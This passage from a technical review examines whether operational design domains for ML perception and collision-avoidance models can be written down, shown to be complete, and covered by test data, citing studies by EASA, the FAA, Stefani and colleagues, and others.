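The details are less convincing. The list includes snow but not rain, apparently because it covers only conditions that appear in the representative example of a reliable cluster. Each exclusion gives a single exact value for brightness, contrast and clearness, so read literally it excludes almost nothing. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that using one example to represent a cluster creates uncertainty. "Reliable" also means only that the algorithm predicts no error for the cluster, and they put the error rate in the conditions they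 kept at about 23 per cent of frames, including an allowance for sampling error.

A domain based on performance also changes whenever developers retrain the model. For this reason, *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2024) proposes updating the ODD after deployment and tries the idea on a lane-change assistant.

Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA combine a written domain with limits drawn from data. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe a model that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off, since no on-board sensor measures it. They trained the model on records from helicopters in service. Its ODD starts from the flight envelope and gives a range for each of 14 parameters, such as speed, altitude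 and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. Engineers may then narrow the domain where the data are too thin or the model performs poorly, but they cannot use the data to extend it beyond the flight envelope.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, questions the premise that experts cannot specify dependencies. Experts can state how often each condition occurs by itself and describe the main dependencies as functions, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates a complete probability model that fits these statements, so the experts do not have to fill in a table with the probability of every combination, which is impractical in a complex domain. Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach on obstacle detection for automatic trains. The experts may still get a dependency wrong or overlook one, so Wiesbrock also proposes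 comparing the model with empirical statistics.

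## Whether the input range of a perception model can be written down

A perception model receives camera pixels, radar echoes, or a lidar's point cloud, which is built by measuring distances with laser pulses, whereas a collision-avoidance model receives quantities such as height and speed. EASA's scheme and the image-level ODD of Cappi and colleagues both require someone to specify which of these perception inputs the model has to handle, in ranges that a reviewer can read and a program can check.

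### The set that engineers want to describe

Let D be the system-level ODD, in which each point d is one combination of conditions. Let N contain the possible sensor noise, and let g be the function that turns conditions and noise into an image. The model then has to handle every image in the set

g(D × N) = { g(d, n) : d in D, n in N }.

This set is too large to list. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, can take about 10 to the power of 15 million values. Size alone does not rule out a written description, since a few inequalities describe the factory shuttle's domain, which contains infinitely many pairs of speed and visibility. Nobody has found equivalent inequalities for images.

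To decide whether an image x belongs to the set, a program would have to find conditions d and noise n for which g(d, n) = x. But nobody has an exact g, and a driving simulator only approximates it. N must also contain much more than electronic noise, because everything that D leaves out, such as a pedestrian's coat or the shadow of a tree, still changes the picture. Writing down a complete N would mean describing everything that can appear in front of a car.

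Two different situations can also produce the same input. If g maps one situation inside D and another outside it to the same input, no rule about inputs can separate them. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, give an example from a much simpler sensor. An airbag system recognised a crash by a certain acceleration, but a pothole caused the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and led to an accident. No threshold on that signal could have separated the two events. Airbags work well in practice because such ambiguous cases are rare. They are a bigger problem for a radar that cannot measure height, which may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car.

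Engineers write limits on a few measurable properties. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) applies this approach to a ground-based camera system that detects intruding drones. The system-level operational design domain (ODD) includes drones between 0.5 and 1 metre in size, from 6 am to 10 pm, in sunny or slightly cloudy weather. The constituent-level ODD limits the object's size and position in the image, the mean brightness, and the main spatial frequencies, which describe how fine or coarse the patterns in the image are.

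Even a list this short is easy to misread. It requires 95 per cent of objects to be between 20 and 100 "px²". Taken literally, the upper limit is the area of a box of 10 by 10 pixels. But when Belcaid and colleagues check their dataset, they count boxes smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, a limit with a hundred times the area, so they probably meant the length of a side.

### What the ranges let through

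Limits on brightness and contrast describe a far larger set than g(D × N), and the proof is short. Suppose an image has n pixels with brightness values x₁ to xₙ. Its mean brightness is

m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n,

and its contrast, measured as the standard deviation, is

s = √( ((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / n ).

Shuffling an image's pixels does not change m or s, because each formula adds up one term per pixel and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Any range that includes a photograph of a pedestrian therefore also includes a scrambled copy that looks like static. The same is true if contrast is measured by the lightest and darkest pixels. An image of only 100 pixels, all different, has about 10¹⁵⁸ arrangements.

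The frequency limit of Belcaid and colleagues would reject many scrambled copies, because shuffling turns a smooth sky into fine grain. But turning a landscape upside down doesn't change its brightness, its contrast or the strength of any spatial frequency, so the upside-down picture still meets all three limits.

Limits on the object's size and position are more informative, but checking them requires knowing where the object is. Labels provide this during development, but in operation only the detector does, so the size of a drone it misses is not measured.

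The drone dataset contains a mild case of the same problem. To meet the limits on brightness and frequency, Belcaid and colleagues combined four small pictures into one, with slight variations. No camera on the site could take such a picture, so it lies outside g(D × N) even though it satisfies the limits. Developers often train detectors on mosaics like this, which can help. Mosaics would be harder to justify in test data, and the team split its data into training, validation and test sets only at the end, so the test set may contain some.

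However, a working camera never delivers static or an upside-down street, so the ranges only have to sort the images it can deliver. The proof shows that the ranges can't define the model's domain, but they could still be a useful filter if most of the model's errors fall on images outside them. More statistics would make the filter tighter, and some out-of-distribution detectors use hundreds, but no reviewer could read a list that long.

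### Why conditions and images do not line up

A named condition such as "night, with street lighting" leaves most of the image unspecified. *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians filmed at night, includes a poorly lit person who is clearly visible against a bright shop window. The same person under the same street lamp might be almost invisible in front of a dark hedge, and that scene would also meet the condition.

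Inferring the condition from the image is no easier. Salvi and colleagues report nearly the same brightness, clearness and contrast values for a highway by day and a city street at night. Both sets of values may come from a single image with one wrong label, in which case the values are correct but the named conditions are unreliable.

Factors also interact. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested a general image classifier on 202,599 portraits of celebrities. It failed to recognise a person in about 6 per cent of them, often reporting an "artifact" instead. The error rate was 44 per cent for people in hats who were not bald and 69 per cent for women in hats. Separate limits on hats and on gender would not show that the combination is worse. In a driving simulation, *On the Assessment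 of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined several kinds of extreme weather with a tree that partly hid a stop sign. Perception stayed below the required robustness as the car approached, but a single run like this cannot show how much the tree contributed.

The camera and the pre-processing change the range again. Belcaid and colleagues mention resizing as a typical step between the camera and the model. If it shrinks an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 640 by 640, a drone that was 30 pixels wide and 30 high becomes 10 wide and 18 high. A size limit that was right for the constituent's input is then wrong for the model's. (The team cut its images into tiles to avoid losing detail in this way.)

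Objects are the hardest part to specify. Spanfelner and colleagues at TÜV SÜD and Bosch argue that it is impossible to describe all existing objects and their classes. Developers can name some distinguishing features and collect examples, but the examples are only a partial specification. Even with thousands of hours of recorded driving, developers can't draw definite conclusions about a sight that the recordings don't contain. A better sensor does not fully solve this. For example, test engineers use dummy cars that look real to the sensor but cause no damage in a collision, so a system that brakes for one has recognized it correctly but has also raised a false alarm.

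"Pedestrian" has the same problem. Anyone defining it would have to decide whether to include people in wheelchairs, children on shoulders and life-size figures on posters, and each included case comes in many poses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors' miss rates rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points when a joint was hidden in the lower body, 12.2 in the upper body and 4.7 in the head. An ODD entry that allows "partly hidden pedestrians" does not distinguish between these cases.

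EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, sorts disturbances to an image by whether they affect pixels, the domain, an object, the scene or the scenario. Brightness limits apply at the pixel level, while weather belongs to the domain level and a hidden leg to the object level. A readable input range would need entries at all five levels, and someone would have to work out how they combine.

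### Letting people set the limits

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from existing images instead of describing the whole set of possible inputs. They measure how much each image can change before people stop recognising what it shows, and require the model to recognise it up to that point.

They measure change with visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that estimates how much of a picture's visual information survives a distortion. An unchanged copy scores 1. The visual change is

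Δ = 1 − VIF,

or 0 if the distortion is invisible or improves the picture. This is more useful than a limit on the settings of the distortion, because the same increase in brightness can help in a dark picture and ruin a light one.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's crowd-working platform, Mechanical Turk. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". The experiment covered eight distortions, including blur, frost, noise and changes of brightness. For each distortion, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of original and distorted pictures and had five people judge every picture, which gave 80,000 answers in total across the eight distortions. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The limit for each distortion is the value of Δ at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

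The team repeated four of the distortions with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. The limits were lower than for the larger photographs of ImageNet:

| Distortion | Limit on Δ, ImageNet | Limit on Δ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

A model meets the requirement if it is at least as accurate on images distorted within the limit as on the originals. A second requirement, with its own limits, is that the model keeps giving the same answer when an image is distorted. This approach avoids the shuffling problem because people cannot recognize a car in static.

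None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell only from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. The statistical margin in that test was about one percentage point, so the model would have needed about 100.5 per cent on the noisy pictures to pass, which is impossible. Some of the models for CIFAR-10 clearly did fail, including one whose accuracy dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

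Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) followed up with *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, which tested 14 distortions across the whole range from the original picture to complete distortion. They found a larger gap between people and models than earlier tests had shown. They also found that some distortions affect people in much the same way as each other, which could reduce the amount of testing needed.

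Testers can use human limits to generate cases, but a car cannot use them to check whether its current view is inside the domain. This is a basic gap in using the limits to write down a domain. Δ compares a picture with its undistorted original, and a car driving through fog has only the foggy picture. The originals are also a sample, so the domain consists of those pictures and whatever people still recognise near them.

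The limits also hold only for one task, one type of image and one type of distortion, as the table shows. A different camera may therefore need a new experiment. Such an experiment requires little viewing time, about 17 minutes per distortion for 5,000 glimpses of 200 milliseconds each. But recognising a car in a photograph is easier than locating a pedestrian at the edge of a wet road, and Hu and colleagues left object detection for later work.

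### Models that fail where people do not

Human limits would describe a model's domain well if models and people found the same images difficult. Their average accuracy has become more similar since 2022, but which does better still depends on the distortion. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test with unusual distortions, the best models matched or slightly outperformed people. Models usually did better on pictures with hidden parts or altered brightness, while people beat most models on pictures distorted by a mosaic or by glitches.

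People and models can have similar average accuracy but make different errors. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared people and video models on questions about how physical scenes unfold. The correlation between question difficulty for people and for models was 0.38, which leaves about 86 per cent of the variation in difficulty for models unexplained. The models also shared more errors with other models than with people. The task is very different from driving, so the exact figure may not apply to pedestrian detectors.

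*NightSteps* describes a driving clip from New York in which a poorly lit pedestrian, briefly hidden by a lamppost, was about to cross. All five human participants predicted that the pedestrian would cross, while Google's Gemini predicted the opposite. Some conditions are difficult for both people and models, though. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a study of underwater images, found that the quality of human labels varied substantially with the environment, and that the conditions were also difficult for detectors.

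Human limits therefore work better as a minimum requirement for a model than as a description of what it can do. It is reasonable to require a car to detect what any driver would see. But a developer who has shown that people can cope with a condition still has to test the model across the full range of that condition.

### Whether named conditions predict errors

If the ranges only have to work as a filter, how well they predict errors is an empirical question. Broad conditions clearly affect detection on average. A preliminary underwater study, also called *Why Domain Matters* (2026), found much better detection in high visibility than in low, and a difference of four to five points between bright and dark images. In road scenes, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that detection was least stable at night. In its example, the detector identified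 a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses.

A result from one condition may not hold in another, even when the ODD includes both. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with lidar detectors that discard detections whose uncertainty is too high. They set the uncertainty threshold in one condition so that wrong detections stayed below a given share of those accepted, then applied it in another. When they counted every frame as independent, some thresholds no longer met this limit after a move from near to far distance, from clear weather to rain, or between two datasets with separately trained detectors. Thresholds that still met the limit after a move rejected most of the correct detections.

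A common quality score, which measures how well uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones, did not fall in rain, so it would not have revealed the problem.

Successive frames from one drive are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead of frames, neither dataset was large enough to decide whether any target limit was met. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. Ten thousand frames from 20 drives are much closer to 20 independent trials than to 10,000.

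Detectors also fail in ordinary conditions. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) ran a simulated pedestrian detector 25 times with the weather fixed, varying the pedestrian, clothing, direction and location. Across these runs and later ones, which included fog, the failures fell into three groups: small pedestrians such as children, poor contrast or clutter, and fog. The framework treats a failure within the agreed assumptions as a violation of the requirement, so developers cannot excuse it afterwards as out of scope.

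Gannamaneni and colleagues provide the best evidence that readable attributes can locate such failures. They used CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, to label pedestrians in driving photographs by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, and took occlusion from the dataset's labels where available. A program then searched for single attributes and pairs of attributes associated with high error rates. On the driving dataset BDD100K, a detector missed about 6 per cent of pedestrians overall and 22 per cent in the worst group. That group contained 14 per cent of the pedestrians but, by these figures, more than half of the misses.

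This is a strong association, but it does not give engineers a usable boundary. The attributes that recurred for this detector and a second model were occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour. A system-level ODD cannot exclude people with a certain skin colour, and cities will not regulate what pedestrians wear. Even in the worst group, the detector found 78 per cent of the people. Developers can use the result to decide which images to collect next.

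The labels were also noisy. CLIP recognised only about 30 per cent of the brightly dressed pedestrians in BDD100K. Gannamaneni and colleagues corrected for such errors, but for one group in a rail dataset the correction seems to have produced an error rate of about 110 per cent, which they report as 100. They also removed small pedestrians, partly because neither people nor CLIP could label them reliably.

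Salvi and colleagues tested prediction more directly and got a less encouraging result. They trained several programs to predict from their eight recorded conditions whether the detector would miss an object in an image, then tested the programs on new images inside the ODD they had derived. By their figures, random guessing caught about 51 per cent of the errors, a decision tree 47 per cent and another standard classifier 39 per cent. All three raised false alarms on 35 to 40 per cent of the images without errors. Their proposed method raised few false alarms but caught only about 4 per cent of the errors.

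Small differences between these figures mean little because the totals of caught and missed errors, which should be the same for every program, range from 40 to 47 per cent of the images. The proposed method caught none of the roughly eleven errors in a second test, which counted only missed cars standing ahead.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies described different things. Salvi and colleagues described whole images and counted an image as an error if the detector missed an object in it, so a clear, bright street could count as an error because of one half-hidden person. Gannamaneni and colleagues described each pedestrian, which is closer to what the detector has to find. Together, the results suggest that an object's attributes predict errors better than the weather does. But a system-level ODD consists mostly of conditions like the weather,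 and an object's attributes are known only after someone or something has found it.

### What result would settle the dispute

The shuffling proof shows that limits on brightness and contrast cannot define the set of valid images. An experiment could settle the open question of whether a readable list can be a good enough boundary for a particular model.

Developers would fix the camera, the pre-processing and the model, then write the list of input ranges before anyone collected test data. The list could pair each performance requirement with explicit ranges of operating context, including sensor noise, as *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes. An independent team would record separate drives in new places for each combination of ranges. The team would separately count the clearly visible people the model missed,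 perhaps using the categories in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which distinguish pedestrians hidden by objects, by other people or by both.

The list would pass if the model met its requirement in every combination and nobody could find a large group of failures within any combination. To guard against chance, the team would search for such groups in half of the drives and check them in the other half. If the team found a group that people could name, such as women in hats, the developers could add a parameter and repeat the test. If the group could be described only as a pattern in the model's internal numbers, the readable list would have failed for that model.

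The celebrity portraits provide weak evidence that such groups exist. A method called Spotlight, which clusters images by the model's internal numbers, found a group of 4,050 images with an error rate of 92 per cent, but gave no description of what they had in common. The worst group that Gannamaneni and colleagues could name from the dataset's own labels had 2,947 images and an error rate of 69 per cent. The comparison is biased in Spotlight's favour, because Spotlight uses the errors to form its clusters and nobody checked this cluster on new images.

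No study described here has run the full experiment, perhaps because it would take so many drives. If each combination needs 300 separate drives, as Patel and Jung's count of independent sequences suggests, a list of only 20 combinations would need 6,000, and the developers might have to repeat them after retraining the model.

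## Whether a written domain can be shown to be complete and covered

Even when an ODD is easy to write down, as for a collision-avoidance model, engineers still have to defend the claims that it names every parameter that matters and that the training and test data cover it as written. People use the word "complete" for both. Engineers can check coverage by counting, but counting within the listed parameters cannot reveal a missing one.

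### Six kinds of data point

Kaakai and colleagues sort data into six categories by their relation to an ODD. Their examples come from the take-off domain, in which the constituent has to handle speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model has to handle only the part of that domain from sea level upwards.

| Category | Where the point lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, with correct values | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
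| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft (for the model) |
| Corner case | Where the limits of several parameters meet | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft (for the constituent) |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain, but only because of a data error | The same outlier, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but outside it if the list of parameters were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft |

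A point can change category from one layer to the next. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a corner case for the constituent but an outlier for the model. A corner the product can never reach, such as an aircraft at rest at 15,000 feet, is also an outlier.

Testers can use edge and corner cases to decide where to look, and a range check catches outliers. Inliers and novelties are harder to find because they pass every range check. An inlier has a wrong value, such as a wrong altitude, which a second, independent measurement could expose. A novelty's values are all correct, but there are too few of them.

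### How a missing parameter stays hidden

The novelty in the example comes from air temperature, which the ODD does not list. The Mach number is the aircraft's speed through the air divided by the speed of sound, and sound travels faster in warm air. A speed that would be Mach 0.3 in the cool air of the training flights is therefore a lower Mach number on a warm day. The model receives 0.225, an ordinary value, and gives the response that was right for 0.225 in cool air.

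The real effect is smaller. The standard temperature at 14,000 feet is −13 °C, and the speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so the air would have to be at about 190 °C for Mach 0.3 to fall to 0.225. On a day 30 °C warmer than standard, Mach 0.3 would become 0.284. But warm air is thinner, which lengthens the take-off run, so temperature can matter for a take-off model even when the Mach number hardly changes.

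A monitor that checks only the listed parameters cannot detect that one is missing. Here it uses only Mach number and altitude, so it must accept both or reject both of two flights that share those values, even if one is in cold air and the other in warm. Stricter thresholds and more training data do not change that. An out-of-distribution detector on the model's inputs has the same problem, because those inputs are the same two numbers. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect such data in operation, they would already have made the relevant quantity a parameter. A check on the model's output can help, but only if the wrong response is also implausible.

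Camera models are in a somewhat better position, because an image records more than the conditions listed in the ODD. If snow had been left out because nobody thought of it, a monitor that compared whole images with the training data might still flag it. The monitor might also flag things that belong in the domain, as SMIRK's did with the construction worker.

Developers can look for a missing parameter by checking whether the same listed values ever require different outputs. If two recorded take-offs have the same Mach number and altitude but clearly different correct outputs, something not on the list must be affecting the result. This check works only if the missing parameter varied during recording. If that parameter is temperature, an archive from a single cold winter would contain no such contradictions, and its developers might conclude that their list was complete.

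### The domain as specified and as operated

An ODD can also name the right parameters but give one the wrong range. The take-off domain ends at Mach 0.4, although heavier aircraft such as freighters often exceed that speed during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude freighters, or they missed a requirement. If they missed one, it will become apparent in service. The "as-operated" domain will then extend to Mach 0.5 while the "as-specified" domain still ends at 0.4, so there will be no training data for the fastest fifth of the as-operated speed range.

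This mistake is easier to catch than a missing temperature because speed is on the list, so a monitor can flag a take-off at Mach 0.45. For this reason, Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse outliers from service and consider whether the ODD should have included them. Widening the range may not be enough, though. If the right response also depends on the aircraft's weight, the freighters show that the ODD lacks a parameter as well as having a wrong limit.

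Operators can also respond to a fault by narrowing the domain, as the US driverless-taxi operator Waymo did in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes how Waymo's vehicles might slow but not stop on higher-speed roads after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, but it had tightened the weather-related limits on where and when the vehicles could operate, and updated their maps. All the affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April.

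The fault depended on the combination of water and a fast road. The vehicles could detect the water, so it was not new to the perception model. A test plan that covered flooded lanes only on slow streets, and fast roads only when dry, would have missed the fault. The weather limits are an indirect fix, since water can stay on a road for hours after the rain stops.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose now that the list of parameters is right. To measure coverage, engineers usually divide each range into bins and treat every combination of bins as a cell. With six parameters in ten bins each, there are

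10⁶ = 1,000,000 cells.

Adding four more conditions with five levels each, such as rain, fog, glare and ambient light, multiplies the one million cells by 5⁴, or 625, to give 625 million. A simulator that ran one test per second would need almost 20 years to test every cell once. One test also gives little information about how often the model fails in that cell. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take 300 independent trials per cell, or 187.5 billion trials for the whole grid.

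Testers can instead use pairwise testing, as SMIRK's developers did, and cover only the pairs of values. The six ten-bin parameters form 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, the four others form 6 pairs with 25 each, and there are 24 mixed pairs with 50 each:

15 × 100 + 24 × 50 + 6 × 25 = 2,850.

Each test covers 45 pairs of bins, because ten parameters form 45 pairs. Covering every pair of bins takes at least 100 tests, since two ten-bin parameters alone have 100 combinations, but a good plan does not need many more. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that EASA's objective LM-16 anticipates pairwise coverage.

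### What a test of every pair leaves out

Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three or more parameters take particular values at once. If each parameter has ten bins, 100 tests can include at most 100 of the 1,000 combinations of any three parameters.

In collision avoidance, this gap includes the collisions themselves. Suppose another aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet above, and the two will be closest in 20 seconds. If the lower aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute, it gains exactly 1,000 feet in that time, and they meet. Now consider three tests:

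- 1,000 feet apart, 20 seconds to go, own aircraft level: they pass 1,000 feet apart.
- 1,000 feet apart, 40 seconds to go, own aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute: it ends up 1,000 feet above the other.
- Same height, 20 seconds to go, own aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute: it again ends up 1,000 feet above.

Together these tests cover all three pairs of values from the collision, so a pairwise coverage measure would show no gap, even though none of the tests includes a collision course. A careful tester would add collision courses, but only because the geometry is well understood. Nobody has a comparable formula for the combinations that make a camera model miss a pedestrian.

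### Shrinking the grid

The alternative is to make the grid smaller and still require that every cell be visited. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage*, Stefani and colleagues propose doing this in stages. Engineers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Where a physical law connects them, engineers can write it as an exact rule and remove the combinations it forbids. Where the connection is known only from data, they can remove very unlikely combinations only if the certification authority accepts this.

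Engineers then divide what remains of the domain into cells, using finer divisions for parameters that matter more to safety. A program lists the cells that contain no point from an executed scenario. Engineers create new scenarios to fill these cells and repeat the check until none is empty.

The worked case is VerticalCAS, the full name of VCAS. Its five inputs are the height difference to the other aircraft in 100 bins, the vertical speed of each aircraft in 32 bins, the time to closest approach in 60 bins, and the previous advisory, which has nine values. Each height bin is 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. The full grid has

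100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

Stefani and colleagues reduce this to 192,000 by giving the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory a single bin each. They then apply two rules. The first removes height differences that the aircraft cannot close in time. Its own vertical speed is at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and the other aircraft flies level, so a near-collision (within 100 feet) is possible only if the height difference in feet is at most

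100 + 53.3 × seconds remaining.

With 10 seconds to go, the limit is 633 feet. Beyond about 26 seconds, the height rule excludes nothing, because the limit exceeds the 1,500 feet in the ODD. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which halves the grid to 96,000 cells. The height rule removes about a fifth of those, leaving 76,416.

Stefani and colleagues checked the result against 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. These rows occupied 6,455 of the original 192,000 cells (3.36 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 cells left after the rules were applied (2.62 per cent). Coverage fell because the rules removed more than two-thirds of the occupied cells. This probably happened because a successful avoidance manoeuvre makes the aircraft move apart. Stefani and colleagues had expected low coverage, since the simulations were not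 designed to fill a grid. But the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage. If the same number of rows had been spread at random over the 192,000 cells, only about seven cells would have stayed empty. The simulation data filled far fewer cells because rows from one encounter follow each other closely and many encounters follow similar paths.

### How safe the reductions are

The paper claims that the rules discard no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the height rule, which assumes the fastest possible climb or descent and so holds whatever the model advises, as long as the other aircraft flies level. If the other aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds would be 1,167 feet instead of 633. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust for this.

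The rule about aircraft that are moving apart is more doubtful. If one aircraft is below another and descending, the gap is growing, but it may stop growing if the model wrongly advises a climb. This false alarm could create the conflict that the rule excludes as impossible, and tests on the reduced grid would miss it.

By far the largest reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000, comes from neither rule. Stefani and colleagues leave out the previous advisory because, they say, it keeps the advice consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But it is still an input to the model and can change the output, so a test in which the previous advisory was "climb" does not show what the model does in the same position after "descend". Restoring all nine of its values would bring the final grid to 687,744 cells, which a simulator could still handle.

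The VerticalCAS case also leaves much of the method untested. There were too few parameters for any to be merged, all the dependencies between them followed from geometry, and each parameter was divided into bins of equal size. Stefani and colleagues call the case a proof of concept and leave larger ODDs to future work. The method also excludes categories that have no natural order. Engineers can convert the time of day into a level of illumination, but a pedestrian's type of clothing has no similar numerical equivalent, and such attributes seem to matter a great deal for models that use camera images.

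A cell counts as covered once one input falls in it, whether or not the model gives the right answer. Stefani and colleagues compare this with an older account of software faults, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the code corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

### Right range, wrong proportions

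A dataset can fill an ODD and still misrepresent it. In their paper on coverage-driven verification, Stefani and colleagues test the proportions separately, with a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the share of cases that the ODD prescribes for a bin and Q the share in the data, the divergence is the sum over all bins of

P × log(P / Q).

It is zero if the shares match and grows when the data neglect bins that the ODD considers common. Take a shuttle site where 40 per cent of encounters happen in fog, and a dataset with only 5 per cent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

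0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.05) ≈ 0.56.

Stefani and colleagues treat anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure, although EASA sets no threshold.

The measure was applied to simulations of VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. The height differences filled 89.65 per cent of their bins, yet the divergence was 1.04. Most of them lay within 500 feet, while the prescribed distribution spread towards 2,800 feet in both directions. The time to closest approach filled every bin and had a divergence of only 0.0002.

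The result for height is hard to interpret because the prescribed bell curve was an assumption; nobody had measured how height differences are distributed in real encounters. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters cluster around small height differences, as the simulated ones did. The simulated data may therefore be more realistic than the target. The paper's procedure for choosing a target does start from real-world records where they exist.

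The choice of statistic also matters. EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test, which checks whether the difference between the data and the target could be due to chance. With nearly two million rows, almost any difference is too large to be due to chance, so the test rejected even the nearly perfect distribution of times. An earlier project by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had found the test less reliable with too little data.

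Stefani and colleagues therefore added Cramér's V, which divides the chi-squared value by the number of rows and takes the square root. The height data scored 0.17 on this measure, or "good", in apparent conflict with the divergence, but this is probably an error. In their discussion, they mention also dividing by the degrees of freedom, which is not in their formula. With 100 bins there are 99 degrees of freedom, so the extra division would make the scores about ten times too small. The corrected score for height would be about 1.7, a clear failure that agrees with the divergence.

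Both measures assess each parameter separately, so they don't show whether combinations of parameters are covered. If half of a dataset's images show fog and half were taken at night, both shares may be right even though no image shows fog at night. Similarly, the VerticalCAS simulations filled most of the height bins and all of the time bins, but only about 3 per cent of the combined cells (with slightly different ranges).

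### What the regulators' projects found

Under EASA's guidance, test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but the guidance does not define that level. In the MLEAP project, which ran until 2024, Airbus Protect and two partners looked for methods that could measure it for EASA. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, drew on more than 80 references, and tried the most promising methods on small datasets and then on aviation tasks.

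No method the team tested could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors. The team called the information from all the methods "fuzzy", said it needed rigorous expert analysis, and found no single method sufficient. They got useful results for collision-avoidance tables and images, but not for recorded speech. The work was difficult partly because most of the tools had been built for other purposes. In a presentation of the project, EASA noted that developers often do not address completeness and representativeness at all.

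MLEAP recommends using both the ODD and the trained model. Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect, then use the model's errors to find where the data are biased or too sparse. This is sensible, but it cannot reveal a condition missing from both the ODD and the test data.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published two relevant reports in the summer of 2026. The more general one, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), recommends new standards and certification processes for AI and better methods for managing the uncertainty of learned models. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) deals more directly with completeness. It was written by engineers at GE and does not represent FAA policy. They construct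 a safety argument for a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown, and assign the system assurance level A, the highest, because a failure could be catastrophic.

Paul and colleagues do not try to show that the list of conditions is complete. They expect the operating conditions of most practical systems to be unbounded, so a model may always receive an ordinary input it was not trained on and give a wrong answer. One of their requirements is that the training data include all "known" variations that can affect the output. That wording is honest, but developers can satisfy the requirement without having thought of temperature. Paul and colleagues list how to test representativeness efficiently in complex domains as an open question.

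The proposed solution relies partly on other aircraft systems. Three cameras with separate perception systems estimate the aircraft's alignment, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This catches errors that differ between the three, but it would miss the same wrong answer from all of them, which could happen if a condition were missing from all their training data.

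They also insist that developers and verifiers use separate datasets, so that nobody can tune the model to the verification data. They note that separate datasets would be unnecessary if the verification data captured the operating conditions completely, which they do not think is possible for a continuous domain.

### Evidence for each claim

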